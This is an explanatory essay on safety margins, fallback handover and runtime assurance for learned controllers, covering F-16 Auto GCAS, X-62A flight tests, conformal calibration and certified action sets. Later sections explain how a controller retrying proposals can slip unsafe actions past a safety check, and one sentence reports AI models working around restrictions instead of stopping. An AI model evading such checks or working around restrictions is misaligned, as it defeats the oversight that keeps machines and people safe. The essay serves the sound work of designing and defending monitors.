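Avoiding interference ranks above avoiding collisions because pilots stop relying on a system that bothers them. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the ground-collision systems of the time, since pilots soon learned to ignore them. An automatic pull-up is much harder to ignore than a warning. One pilot interviewed during Auto GCAS's development thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The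 FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which explains the design for an open-source version, adds that repeated false pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot and so help cause the accidents the system is meant to prevent.

A larger margin can therefore make flying more dangerous. Suppose the system prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on. If a larger margin raised this to 99% but annoyed pilots into switching the system off on one flight in twenty, the system would prevent only about 94% overall.

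### A margin with an upper limit

In a 1995 study of how late the system had to act, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. Each pilot started a recovery at their own comfort threshold, then rated its timing and their anxiety. From these ratings the developers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds of *time available*, meaning how much longer the aircraft could have kept diving before a recovery would scrape the ground. If Auto GCAS acts with less than 1.5 seconds available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the developers don't count the recovery as a nuisance.

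Unlike a factor of safety, which sets a minimum margin, this limit sets a maximum. The system has to act with more than zero and less than 1.5 seconds available, and errors in navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot all have to fit inside that interval. In the 10-degree dive above, the interval amounts to 65 metres of height, so a 30-metre error in the map alone would use up almost half of it. Pilots can also choose between a normal mode and one with minimal buffers for low flying, which interrupts them less but gives less protection.

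A system with more escape manoeuvres could wait longer before acting. Transport and light aircraft climb less well than fighters but can usually turn more tightly because they fly more slowly, so designs for them also consider climbing turns to the left and right. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a common approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and start it just before it is too late.

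By 2009, according to Skoog, an experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of development, with over 40 evaluation pilots. For a new series of tests over smooth terrain, the team planned to simulate every run first. The crew would begin with at least four seconds to react if the system failed, then work down to 3, 2 and 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. The shortest time, 1.5 seconds, is the upper end of the nuisance-free range, so these runs would approach the timing intended for service without going below its upper limit. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 103 test flights in the programme before the laboratory handed its work to the fighter programmes in 2010.

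Hobbs and colleagues attribute pilots' trust to "keeping the number of false alarms very low", but give no rate. As with the evacuations at Bingham Canyon, nobody can tell from the successes how often the system acts unnecessarily.

### Saves, and accidents it did not prevent

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) credits Auto GCAS with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

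Some of these pilots might have avoided a crash without the system, but the earlier accident rate provides a rough check. An Air Force article republished by DefenceTalk reports 34 F-16 crashes into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is 2.6 crashes a year, compared with about 1.4 saved aircraft a year up to 2019. If the saves had far outnumbered the earlier crashes, many of the pilots would presumably have pulled up by themselves. It is plausible that the save rate is lower than the earlier crash rate, because the Air Force first installed the system on newer F-16s, which have digital flight controls, and Asia Times reported that the older ones were still waiting for it.

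AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. Even if both figures are right, about a quarter of the deaths would still occur.

Some crashes since 2014 also look like the kind Auto GCAS was built to prevent. U.S. Air Force investigators found that on 1 December 2014 an F-16 pilot deliberately went below the minimum safe altitude, then kept descending without noticing and hit the ground. Installation had only just begun, so this aircraft may not have had the system.

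The crash of Thunderbirds pilot Major Stephen Del Bagno on 4 April 2018 is harder to classify. Air Combat Command says that he flew upside down for about 22 seconds and then entered a descending half-loop. Air Force Times (2018) reported that the swing from −2.06 g to 8.56 g made him lose consciousness for about five seconds, and that he started trying to recover the aircraft about a second before impact. But the FAA VAIL project counts no F-16 accidents of this type in more than eight years since installation. Both accounts can be right only if the collision-avoidance system was absent, switched off or inhibited on his aircraft, or if the project classifies the crash differently.

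In another F-16 crash, in South Korea, a partial electrical failure began 11 seconds after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Within 30 seconds it had disabled both Auto GCAS and the navigation system that shows the pilot where the horizon is. A fallback that shares its power supply and sensors with the main controller can fail just when it is most needed.

### If the pilot were a neural network

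Parts of this design would work just as well with a learned pilot, because the path of a 5 g pull-up depends on the aircraft, regardless of who was flying it beforehand. The exception is the short delay before the recovery begins. An unconscious pilot is unlikely to start a violent manoeuvre in that second, but a neural network might, so the designer would have to assume it gives the worst command the aircraft can carry out, as in the cart example.

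The order of the requirements is harder to justify for a learned pilot. Auto GCAS can stand down when its data are doubtful because a trained human is nearly always flying competently. A network can't be relied on in this way if it gets its inputs from the same failed navigation unit, and if the fallback stands down too, nothing reliable is in control. The designer would need independent sensors, or a second fallback that can work without the missing data. Letting the network switch the fallback off would also be unwise, although human pilots insisted on being able to do so themselves.

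The 1.5-second limit would also need a new justification, since it came from the comfort thresholds of human pilots. Taking over early from a network still has a drawback, because operators may switch off a fallback that ruins every mission. They would have to base the limit on the missions the fallback interrupts.

The F-16 record is also a poor guide to how often a learned pilot would need rescuing. Human pilots fly into the ground because they faint, get disoriented or are distracted. A network may instead fly towards the ground with high confidence in a situation its training did not cover, and every aircraft with the same network may make the same mistake.

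### Learned pilots and a safety filter on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified F-16 that software can fly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it in the Air Combat Evolution programme, which aims to increase trust in combat autonomy. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), the programme began with a tournament between dogfighting agents from eight companies. An agent later flew the X-62A on several sorties against simulated adversaries with various simulated weapons.

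These flights showed that an agent could fly a real fighter under restricted conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative adversaries. Two further programmes are meant to go beyond this. AIR will study several agents that see only part of the situation, and VENOM will use operationally configured F-16s as test aircraft. To set a handover threshold from such flights, engineers would need to know how often a person or monitor took over and how close the aircraft was to its limits each time.

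In another set of X-62A flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits that a filter called Guardrails was meant to enforce. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, on one side of a virtual fence, and between 0.2 and 4 g, in various combinations.

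Guardrails blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The backup's share is

share = exp(−β × h)

where h is roughly the smallest clearance the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how quickly the share rises as the clearance shrinks. If β gives each side half the control at a clearance of 200 feet, the pilot keeps 97% at 1,000 feet, 16% at 50 feet and nothing at zero. An average of two safe commands can be unsafe, as it was for the truck and the boulder. Guardrails avoids this problem, at least in theory, because the backup has full control by the time no clearance is left.

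The limits also affect each other, since a lower g limit would force the filter to turn the aircraft away from the fence sooner. A level turn at bank angle φ requires 1 / cos φ g and has a radius of speed² / (9.81 × tan φ). At 200 metres per second, a 60-degree bank requires 2 g and has a radius of 2.4 kilometres, while a 75-degree bank requires 3.9 g and has a radius of 1.1 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the fence needs about one radius of room to turn away. In one test Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees, close to the steepest level turn that 4 g allows.

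The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and behind the fence throughout, but it exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had limited the commanded g on the assumption that the aircraft would follow without overshooting, but the real controls were more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest either a better model or an extra margin on the commanded g. The filter also intervened rather far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the researchers had prioritized leaving the pilot some authority there.

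A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is in some ways a harsher test than a learned agent that mostly stays within them. But a network can change its commands much faster than a pilot can move a stick, and it might find combinations that no pilot would try. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), applied a related filter to a neural network trained by trial and error. In a simulation of the X-62A, the filter kept the aircraft safe after the researchers had tuned its parameters.

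### What standards and regulators ask for

Engineers call Simplex designs, safety filters and similar arrangements *runtime assurance*. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* identifies ASTM F3269, a standard published in 2017 and revised in 2021, as the first set of recommendations for certifying aircraft this way. The paper describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. The link to the F-16 is fairly direct, since Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, trace their use of the standard on a highly autonomous aircraft back to the ground-collision work on fighters.

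European and American regulators have been moving in the same direction. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) summarises guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2024 and 2026) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (2024), along with a joint industry standard still in development. It says that all of these put the learned component behind an independently designed monitor, bound it with hard constraints and keep a human supervising. Grosvenor and colleagues sell a system built on this pattern, so they have a reason to emphasise the agreement. They acknowledge that concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard do not amount to a single certification regime.

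Even with a monitor, the learned controller would need to be safe to some degree on its own. Suppose a monitor stopped 98% of dangerous descents, the figure AFRL gives for Auto GCAS. To keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours, the learned pilot could then begin a dangerous descent no more than once in 20 million hours, and flight tests alone could hardly establish a rate that low. A more reliable monitor would relax this requirement, but only if it did not fail in the same situations as the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues likewise see runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system's safety, but say that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

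## Setting the handover threshold from data

Auto GCAS can predict its recovery path because engineers have a model of how an F-16 responds to a 5 g pull. Many machines with learned controllers have no such model. A car that steers by camera may use neural networks for both its main controller and its fallback, and nobody can derive from equations which images show a recoverable state. In such cases, engineers have to estimate the threshold from recorded runs, much as Salamon and Munro estimated pillar strength from collapsed and standing pillars.

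### A margin from 99 errors

*Conformal prediction* turns a list of past errors into a margin with a known miss rate. Suppose a mine's engineers don't trust their formula for the stopping distance of haul trucks. They make 99 test stops, which they did not use to build the formula, and record how much further each truck travelled than predicted. If they accept a 5% chance that the margin will be too small, they sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th, which might be 3.1 metres. The fallback then brakes 3.1 metres earlier than the formula requires.

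The guarantee comes from counting. If the next stop is just like the 99 test stops, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined list, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest test error. In general, for n errors and an allowed miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that this works for any predictor and any distribution of errors. A bad predictor only makes the margin larger. The proof does require the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the old runs and the new one was equally likely. Test stops from July and a new stop in January are not exchangeable.

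The method also needs at least 19 test stops for a 5% miss rate. With fewer, k is larger than n and no finite margin gives that rate. For a miss rate of one in a million, it needs at least 999,999 stops.

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of test stops the mine might have recorded. Across sets of 99 stops, the true miss rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and there is roughly a one in ten chance that it is above 8%. The margin also doesn't limit the size of a miss, so a truck that overruns might do so by ten centimetres or by twenty metres.

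### Calibrating the switch, then the whole run

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a handover rule. In its simulation, a car has to overtake a slower vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. The nominal controller drives forward without reacting to either vehicle. The fallback is a learned controller trained to keep the car as far from a collision as possible.

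Training the fallback also produces a *value function*, which estimates the smallest clearance the car would have if the fallback took over now. A positive value means that the state should be recoverable. The estimate can be too optimistic, so Tabbara and colleagues calibrate it. They simulate 10,000 runs, pick one random state from each, let the fallback drive from there, and record by how much the estimate exceeded the clearance that the fallback achieved. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a margin q, and the fallback takes over when

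estimated value of the next state − q ≤ 0

They trained five versions of the fallback and its value function from different random starting weights, and tested each in 50 runs with an allowed miss rate of 6%:

| Controller | Margin q | Runs that ended in a collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller alone | – | 46% |
| With model 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| With model 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| With model 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
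| With model 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| With model 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| With all five models | – | 4% |

Model 2, which had the largest margin, did worst. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large margin hands control over while the car is still far from danger, where the fallback drives unpredictably because it trained mostly on states close to danger. A simpler explanation is that model 2 learned badly, since the margin measures the model's error. This fits the table, where failures rise with the margin throughout. Both explanations could be true. Widening a coal pillar makes it stronger, but calling a learned fallback earlier may put it in situations it handles worse.

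When all five models are used together, the nominal controller keeps driving as long as at least one model rates the next state as safe after subtracting its margin. Otherwise, the car follows the fallback with the highest rating. The car crashed twice in 50 runs with all five models and once with the best single model, which is no real difference. The advantage of using all five is that the engineers don't need to know in advance which model is the bad one. But relying on the most optimistic of five estimates makes an error more likely, and the risk grows with the number of models.

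The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the calibration. They recorded the 10,000 runs with a switch that had no margin, but adding the margin changes when the car switches and therefore which states it visits. As a second check, they fix the rule, make N new runs with it and count the k runs that fail. The probability that another run will be safe then follows a Beta distribution over the values from 0 to 1, with parameters N − k and k + 1. For 2 failures in 50 runs, the mean of this probability is 94%, but a failure rate as high as 12% is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

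This second check simply counts failures. It works even if the value function is wrong, provided the new runs start from the same mix of situations the car will meet in service.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

The margin can also change while the machine runs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the predicted value of each action with the value calculated from the next camera image. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin, the step counts as a miss. The method then updates the allowed miss rate:

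new rate = old rate + 0.05 × (target − miss)

where miss is 1 or 0. With a target of 20%, each miss lowers the rate by 4 percentage points and each success raises it by 1, so the two balance when one step in five is a miss. A lower rate means a larger margin. Five misses in a row take the rate from 20% to zero, at which point the margin becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

A simulated car trained at constant speed was tested with random disturbances to its speed and steering. With a fixed threshold, it spent an average of 3.4 of about 600 steps per run in states rated unsafe, compared with 2.4 with the adaptive threshold. The difference was larger on a harder course with movable obstacles, where the car spent 287 of 1,000 steps in such states without a fallback, 140 with a fixed threshold, and between 20 and 54 with the adaptive one, depending on the target.

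On the harder course, both thresholds cut the number of times the car reached its goal by about four fifths, from 5.9 per run without a fallback to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with the adaptive one. Operators will want to switch off a fallback that prevents this much work, as F-16 pilots would have switched off a system that made false pull-ups.

The safety results are also weaker than they look, because "unsafe" here means that the learned value function assigned the state a low value. The same network triggers the handover and scores the outcome, so a hazard it can't detect would not appear in the results.

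Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft because it limits only the long-run share of misses. After 600 steps, that share is within about 3 percentage points of the 20% target. Such a guarantee is useful if the machine survives its misses and can learn from them. Bingham Canyon's engineers also raised a threshold after a slide came earlier than forecast, but they had evacuated the pit before the slide.

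### How many mistakes an agent can afford

A different approach measures how much room for error a situation leaves. It comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the approach with Pong, a video game like table tennis. An agent that keeps the ball centred on its paddle can recover from a few wrong moves, while one that catches the ball at the paddle's edge may lose the point after a single mistake.

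*Criticality* here means an agent's expected loss of reward if it takes n random actions in a row, starting now, and then returns to its usual policy. The *safety margin* is the largest n for which this loss stays within a chosen tolerance. Suppose the agent would lose 0.2 points after one random action, 0.4 after two, 0.9 after four and 2.1 after eight. Among these four values of n, the margin is 4 for a tolerance of 1 point and 2 for a tolerance of half a point.

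Measuring criticality requires many simulations of the future, which is too slow for a running machine. The agent therefore uses a *proxy* that it can compute instantly, the gap between its ratings of the best and worst available actions. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) links this proxy to criticality in advance. The researchers play 1,000 games, choose one moment in each, and replay it with between 1 and 32 random actions, at least ten times for each number. For every value of the proxy, they find the loss that 95% of such moments do not exceed. The running agent can then look up its margin in the resulting table.

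Grushin and colleagues want to use low safety margins to call for a person's attention. To turn the margin into a handover rule, an engineer would also have to consider how long the handover takes. If the agent acts ten times a second and a person needs two seconds to take control, the agent takes 20 more actions before the handover is complete. Dividing the safety margin by those 20 actions gives a factor of safety for the handover, which should be well above 1.

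In tests on Beamrider, a shooting game, an agent trained with a method called A3C had 47% of its losses at moments in the lowest 5% of safety margins. That is about nine times the share expected by chance, so a supervisor who watched only those moments might prevent nearly half the losses. For an agent trained with another method, APE-X, that share was only 22%.

The average margins show how much warning a supervisor would get. With a tolerance of 1 point, they were:

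| Moment | A3C agent | APE-X agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole game | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Four steps before a loss | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Two steps before | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| One step before | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The A3C agent's margin was already low four steps before a loss, but the APE-X agent's margin was still close to normal at that point, so a supervisor would have had about two steps to react with the APE-X agent.

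### What the proxy misses

Random actions are a mild test. A cart that accelerates and brakes at random stays fairly close to its original speed, but a network that mistakes a wall for open floor may accelerate at every step. A margin of 20 random mistakes could therefore leave room for only a few mistakes in the same direction. Grushin and colleagues considered using the action that the agent rates worst instead, but rejected this because the rating may be wrong and the action harmless.

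The definition also assumes that the agent usually acts well. If it is about to destroy itself, random actions may be no worse than its own, and by definition its criticality would then be low and its margin large. In Beamrider the proxy was often high at such moments anyway, probably because the agent had learned that they matter. This made the margins more useful than their definition suggests, but an agent in a completely unfamiliar situation might not recognise the danger.

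A skilled agent can also have a poor proxy. One Pong agent won nearly every point, yet its proxy underestimated the importance of a whole range of situations. The researchers also left out the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values because they had too little data there. When they checked the tables on games they had held back, the losses stayed within the 95% limit at least 93% of the time. But they roughly estimate that only 35 to 51 moments support each part of a table, so few that a limit meant to hold 95% of the time could hold as little as 85% of the time.

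Building such a table requires a simulator that engineers can rewind, since nobody would drive a real haul truck at random to measure the consequences. The margin is then only as reliable as the simulator, and Grushin and colleagues leave its real-world accuracy to future work.

There is little public evidence from outside games. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, extend the method to agents that plan ahead. They also applied it to scenarios in AFSIM, a simulation framework, but those examples are not public, and the published ones come from Beamrider again. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) scores real driving situations by criticality, using signs such as sudden braking and closeness to the edge of the road, but it uses the scores to choose training examples, not to trigger a handover.

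### Right on average, wrong on the ramp

A miss rate of 5% is an average over all situations, so the misses can all occur in one kind of situation. If 4% of a truck's stops are on a wet ramp, the 3.1-metre margin could be too small on every one of them and still meet its guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's forecasts are right for 95% of patients but for none under 25.

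Earlier work had proved that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 95% in every individual situation only by giving infinitely wide margins almost everywhere. This is because behaviour might change abruptly between the recorded situations, and no finite set of runs can rule that out.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. They proved that no method can do this much better than the crude solution of requiring 99.5% overall. The crude solution works because even if all the misses, at most 0.5% of cases, fall in a single group containing 10% of cases, that group's miss rate is at most 5%.

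Engineers can do better if they name the groups in advance. For example, they can calibrate wet ramps separately if they have at least 19 stops on them. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops a more general method of this kind, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides tools to measure how unevenly a method's misses are spread. But engineers first have to suspect that wet ramps are different. South African engineers learned that some coalfields needed separate treatment only after pillars there had collapsed at high safety factors.

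### When the calibration runs no longer match

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how well error margins work when a machine acts differently than it did during calibration. They used 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and a learned model that predicts what the camera will see next. The model made larger errors on larger movements. They calibrated the margins mostly on small movements and tested them mostly on large ones, without changing the arm or the model. Margins meant to cover 90% of errors covered only 55%, and margins meant to cover 95% covered 71%.

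They could repair this by weighting each calibration error according to how much more common its situation is in service than in calibration. With weights estimated from the data, coverage returned to 91%. Van der Merwe and Mathey did something similar when they counted each standing pillar case as about 65 real panels.

Weighting reduces the effective sample size, though. In the hardest test, a few large movements received most of the weight, so 500 calibration errors gave only as much information as about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights raised that number to 125 but cut coverage to 84%. The method also can't give weight to a situation that never occurred during calibration, and it assumes that the same action in the same recorded situation still has the same effect. If the engineers did not record which stops were wet, weighting will not correct for rain. Mittal and Gupta's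 guarantee covers only single predictions, while a handover has to work over a whole sequence of actions.

A new threshold can itself cause a mismatch between calibration and operation. If a truck starts braking 3.1 metres earlier, other drivers may learn to pull into the gap, and the truck then meets more sudden obstacles than it did during calibration. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) examines this problem for machines that share a space with others who react to them. Recalibrating on the new runs changes the threshold again, which can change the drivers' behaviour again.

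Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with this circularity. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset for each change of controller. For example, if engineers can show that an update changes the error of any run by at most 0.6 metres, a margin of 3.1 metres becomes 3.7. Showing this requires some knowledge of how the machine responds, which the engineers lacked to begin with. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to account for their influence on the choice of controller. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some other methods guarantee only a long-run average miss rate, or show that repeated recalibration eventually settles down without guaranteeing the miss rate before then.

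Engineers can also check during operation whether their assumptions still hold. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. Its safety proof relies on six assumptions, including that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that the sonar does not miss obstacles. A monitor estimates the confidence in each assumption.

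The doubts add up when the monitor combines its estimates. If it is 95% confident in each of the six assumptions, it can guarantee only 70% confidence that all of them hold. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore count only the assumptions that are relevant at the moment. While the vehicle detects no obstacle, errors in measuring the distance to one don't matter, so four assumptions remain and the guaranteed confidence rises to 80%. They suggest that a drop in confidence could trigger a fallback, but leave its design open.

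### Three million clean runs

Even with perfectly matched data, showing that failures are rare takes a very large number of runs. If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs have no failures is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n runs without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The Beta distribution that Tabbara and colleagues use gives the same bound when k is zero.

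300 clean runs support a failure rate below 1%, while supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. If each run is a ten-minute haul, that is 57 years of continuous driving for one truck, or about seven months for a fleet of 100. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. Strictly, each update to the learned controller also restarts the count. The runs also need to be independent tests, and a hundred hauls down the same dry road in one afternoon are not.

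A simulator can easily produce 3 million runs, but the bound then applies only to the simulator. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, for example, passed every simulated run with a look-ahead that proved far too short for the real robot. Extrapolating from a few hundred errors to a one-in-a-million error doesn't help either, because it has the same problem with tails as it does for structures.

Testing the controller and the handover separately looks more promising. If the learned controller needs the fallback in at most one run in a thousand, and the handover fails in at most one in a thousand of those cases, the overall failure rate is at most one in a million. Establishing each of the two rates takes only about 3,000 tests without a failure. But if the controller needs the fallback once per thousand runs, ordinary driving would take 3 million runs to produce 3,000 handovers, so engineers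 have to provoke them, for instance by making the machine steer the wrong way. The calculation is valid only if the handover works as reliably when the controller actually fails as it does in these staged tests.

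## When the controller searches for actions that the safety check will pass

Engineers choose the bad commands when they stage a failure, but in service the learned controller chooses them. This is its sharpest difference from rock. The load on a coal pillar depends on the pillar's depth and the layout of the mine, and it doesn't change because an engineer has calculated that the pillar can take 1.6 times as much. But if a safety check refuses a controller's command, the controller can propose others until one passes. A controller trained with the check in place can do this over millions of proposals.

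### Fifty tries at a 5% check

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out how repeated tries affect a check's error rate. Suppose a statistical test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions, and a robot is in a spot where every action its planner can find is unsafe. The planner proposes one action after another and carries out the first that passes. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe action passes within k tries is

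1 − 0.95^k

The result is very different if the errors are related:

| Tries | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

Errors coincide when they share a cause. If the check has misjudged the distance to a wall, it may pass every command that drives into the wall, so trying again makes no difference. Errors are independent if, for instance, the check runs a fresh, noisy simulation for each command. In the worst case the errors never coincide, so the check wrongly passes each new command in a different 5% of cases. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which column applies.

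Planners ordinarily retry after a refusal and pick the best of several candidates, so all of this can happen even when the controller isn't trying to defeat the check.

Picking the best-looking candidate causes problems even when the safety check has refused nothing. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 100 routes all clear an obstacle by 3 metres, and the model's estimates vary independently around that figure with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The best-looking route will seem to have about 5.5 metres of clearance. A margin of 1.64 metres covers the error for 95% of routes picked at random, but for the best-looking of the 100 it is too small more than 99% of the time. A conformal margin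 calibrated on single routes would have the same weakness.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this by having the check work out the set of actions it will permit before it considers the controller's proposal. The engineers limit the chance that this set contains even one unsafe action. If that chance is 5%, the controller can propose fifty actions or pick the worst one in the set, and the chance that it carries out an unsafe action at that decision is still at most 5%.

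Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker condition is enough if the limit has to hold for every possible controller. If the set contains an unsafe action more often than the limit allows, a controller that could identify that action could choose it every time and so exceed the limit. Their proof even allows for a controller with complete information about the machine's true state and the noise in its sensors. Real controllers have much less information, so the limit is cautious for them.

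Slope engineers already do something similar. A slope slides on its weakest surface, so their software calculates the factor of safety for many trial surfaces and reports the lowest. Checking one surface at random would usually give a higher value.

The check tracks every state the machine might be in, given its sensor readings, and permits only the actions that are safe in all of them. The haul truck's safety filter permitted an acceleration of up to 2.5 metres per second squared at 10 metres per second and 40 metres from the limit. Suppose the sensors can only establish that the truck is 38 to 42 metres from the limit and moving at 9.5 to 10.5 metres per second. The check then has to use the worst case, 38 metres and 10.5 metres per second, and the permitted acceleration drops to 1.4 metres per second squared. The calculation has no randomness, so the controller can't get a different answer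 by trying again. The remaining risk is that the true distance or speed lies outside the assumed range.

That range is easy to get wrong when a machine has many sensors. If an engineer takes a separate 95% interval for each of 13 independent measurements, all 13 intervals are correct only 51% of the time. To be 95% sure that all 13 are correct, without assuming independence, the engineer has to widen each interval from 1.96 standard deviations to about 2.89.

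### No way around the check

The guarantee depends on a *no-bypass condition*: the controller can affect the motors only by proposing an action in the permitted set, and the fallback takes over if the controller proposes any other action.

The controller's output also must not be able to enlarge the set of permitted actions. The controller can safely suggest twenty actions if only those also in the certified set are permitted, because this can only make the set smaller. But a rule that skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence would let it bypass the check, since it could report high confidence every time.

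Wan and colleagues' proof covers a single check on a single route to the actuators, and they say the accounting would have to be redone for several checks on separate channels. A haul truck whose brakes and throttle run through one computer can plausibly meet this condition. It is harder for software agents to meet, because they may have many tools and network connections. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI models often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

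### Replacing the controller

Over a whole run of T decisions, Wan and colleagues' bound is

chance of leaving the operating limits ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

Γ is the chance that the assumed range of states ever fails to include the true state. Each ε is the chance that the check miscomputes the permitted set at one decision. η is the chance that the design-time safety case, including the proof that the fallback works, is wrong.

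The computation should be deterministic because the middle term adds up the chance of error in every decision. A ten-minute haul with 20 checks a second has 12,000 decisions. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the middle term is 1.2, and a bound above 1 is useless. If the computation is deterministic and correct, every ε is zero. With Γ and η at one in 10,000 each, the bound for the whole haul is one in 5,000.

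Wan and colleagues' bound does not depend on the controller, so engineers can retrain the controller, or replace it in the middle of a run, without repeating the safety argument. This is an advantage over multiplying the controller's failure rate by the handover's, as the previous section did. If a new version needs the fallback ten times as often, that product rises tenfold, so engineers have to measure the controller's rate again after every update. Under the bound, a worse controller hands over more often, but the limit on risk stays the same.

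This treatment doesn't cover a threshold calibrated on one controller's runs, because a new controller may visit different states. Wan and colleagues also present no experiments, and they assume that the safe actions in each state are already known. For many learned controllers, finding those actions is the hardest part. Their condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, since an action that can't be certified may still be harmless.

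### When two states look alike

A perfect computation can't make up for sensors that don't distinguish dangerous states from harmless ones. Suppose the haul truck is travelling at 20 metres per second, 80 metres from the limit, and the controller proposes to hold that speed for another second. On a dry road this is safe, because the truck needs 46 metres to stop and would still have 60. On a wet road it needs 73 metres, so it has to start braking now. The check relies on a camera alone to detect whether the road is wet.

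The relevant measure is the *total-variation distance* between the distributions of camera images from wet and dry roads. This is the most that the state of the road can change the probability of any result based on the images. It is 0 if wet and dry roads look identical on camera and 1 if the images are always enough to tell them apart.

Suppose the distance is 0.1 and the engineers accept a 5% error limit. On a wet road, the check may permit the action at most 5% of the time. Its decision depends only on the images, so it can permit the action at most 10 percentage points more often on a dry road, which makes 15%. On a dry road, where the action is safe and useful, the check therefore refuses it at least 85% of the time. Wan and colleagues' second theorem states this in general:

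error rate + refusal rate + distance ≥ 1

To keep the error limit at 5% and refuse no more than 20% of useful actions, the engineers would need a distance of at least 0.75. A better algorithm cannot remove this limit, because it comes from the images. More images may help, but slowly. In a standard model with Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues' upper limit on the distance only doubles when the number of readings quadruples. If the camera records nothing that differs between wet and dry roads, no number of images is enough.

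Feijão Dam I had this problem, since its movements before the collapse looked like ordinary settlement.

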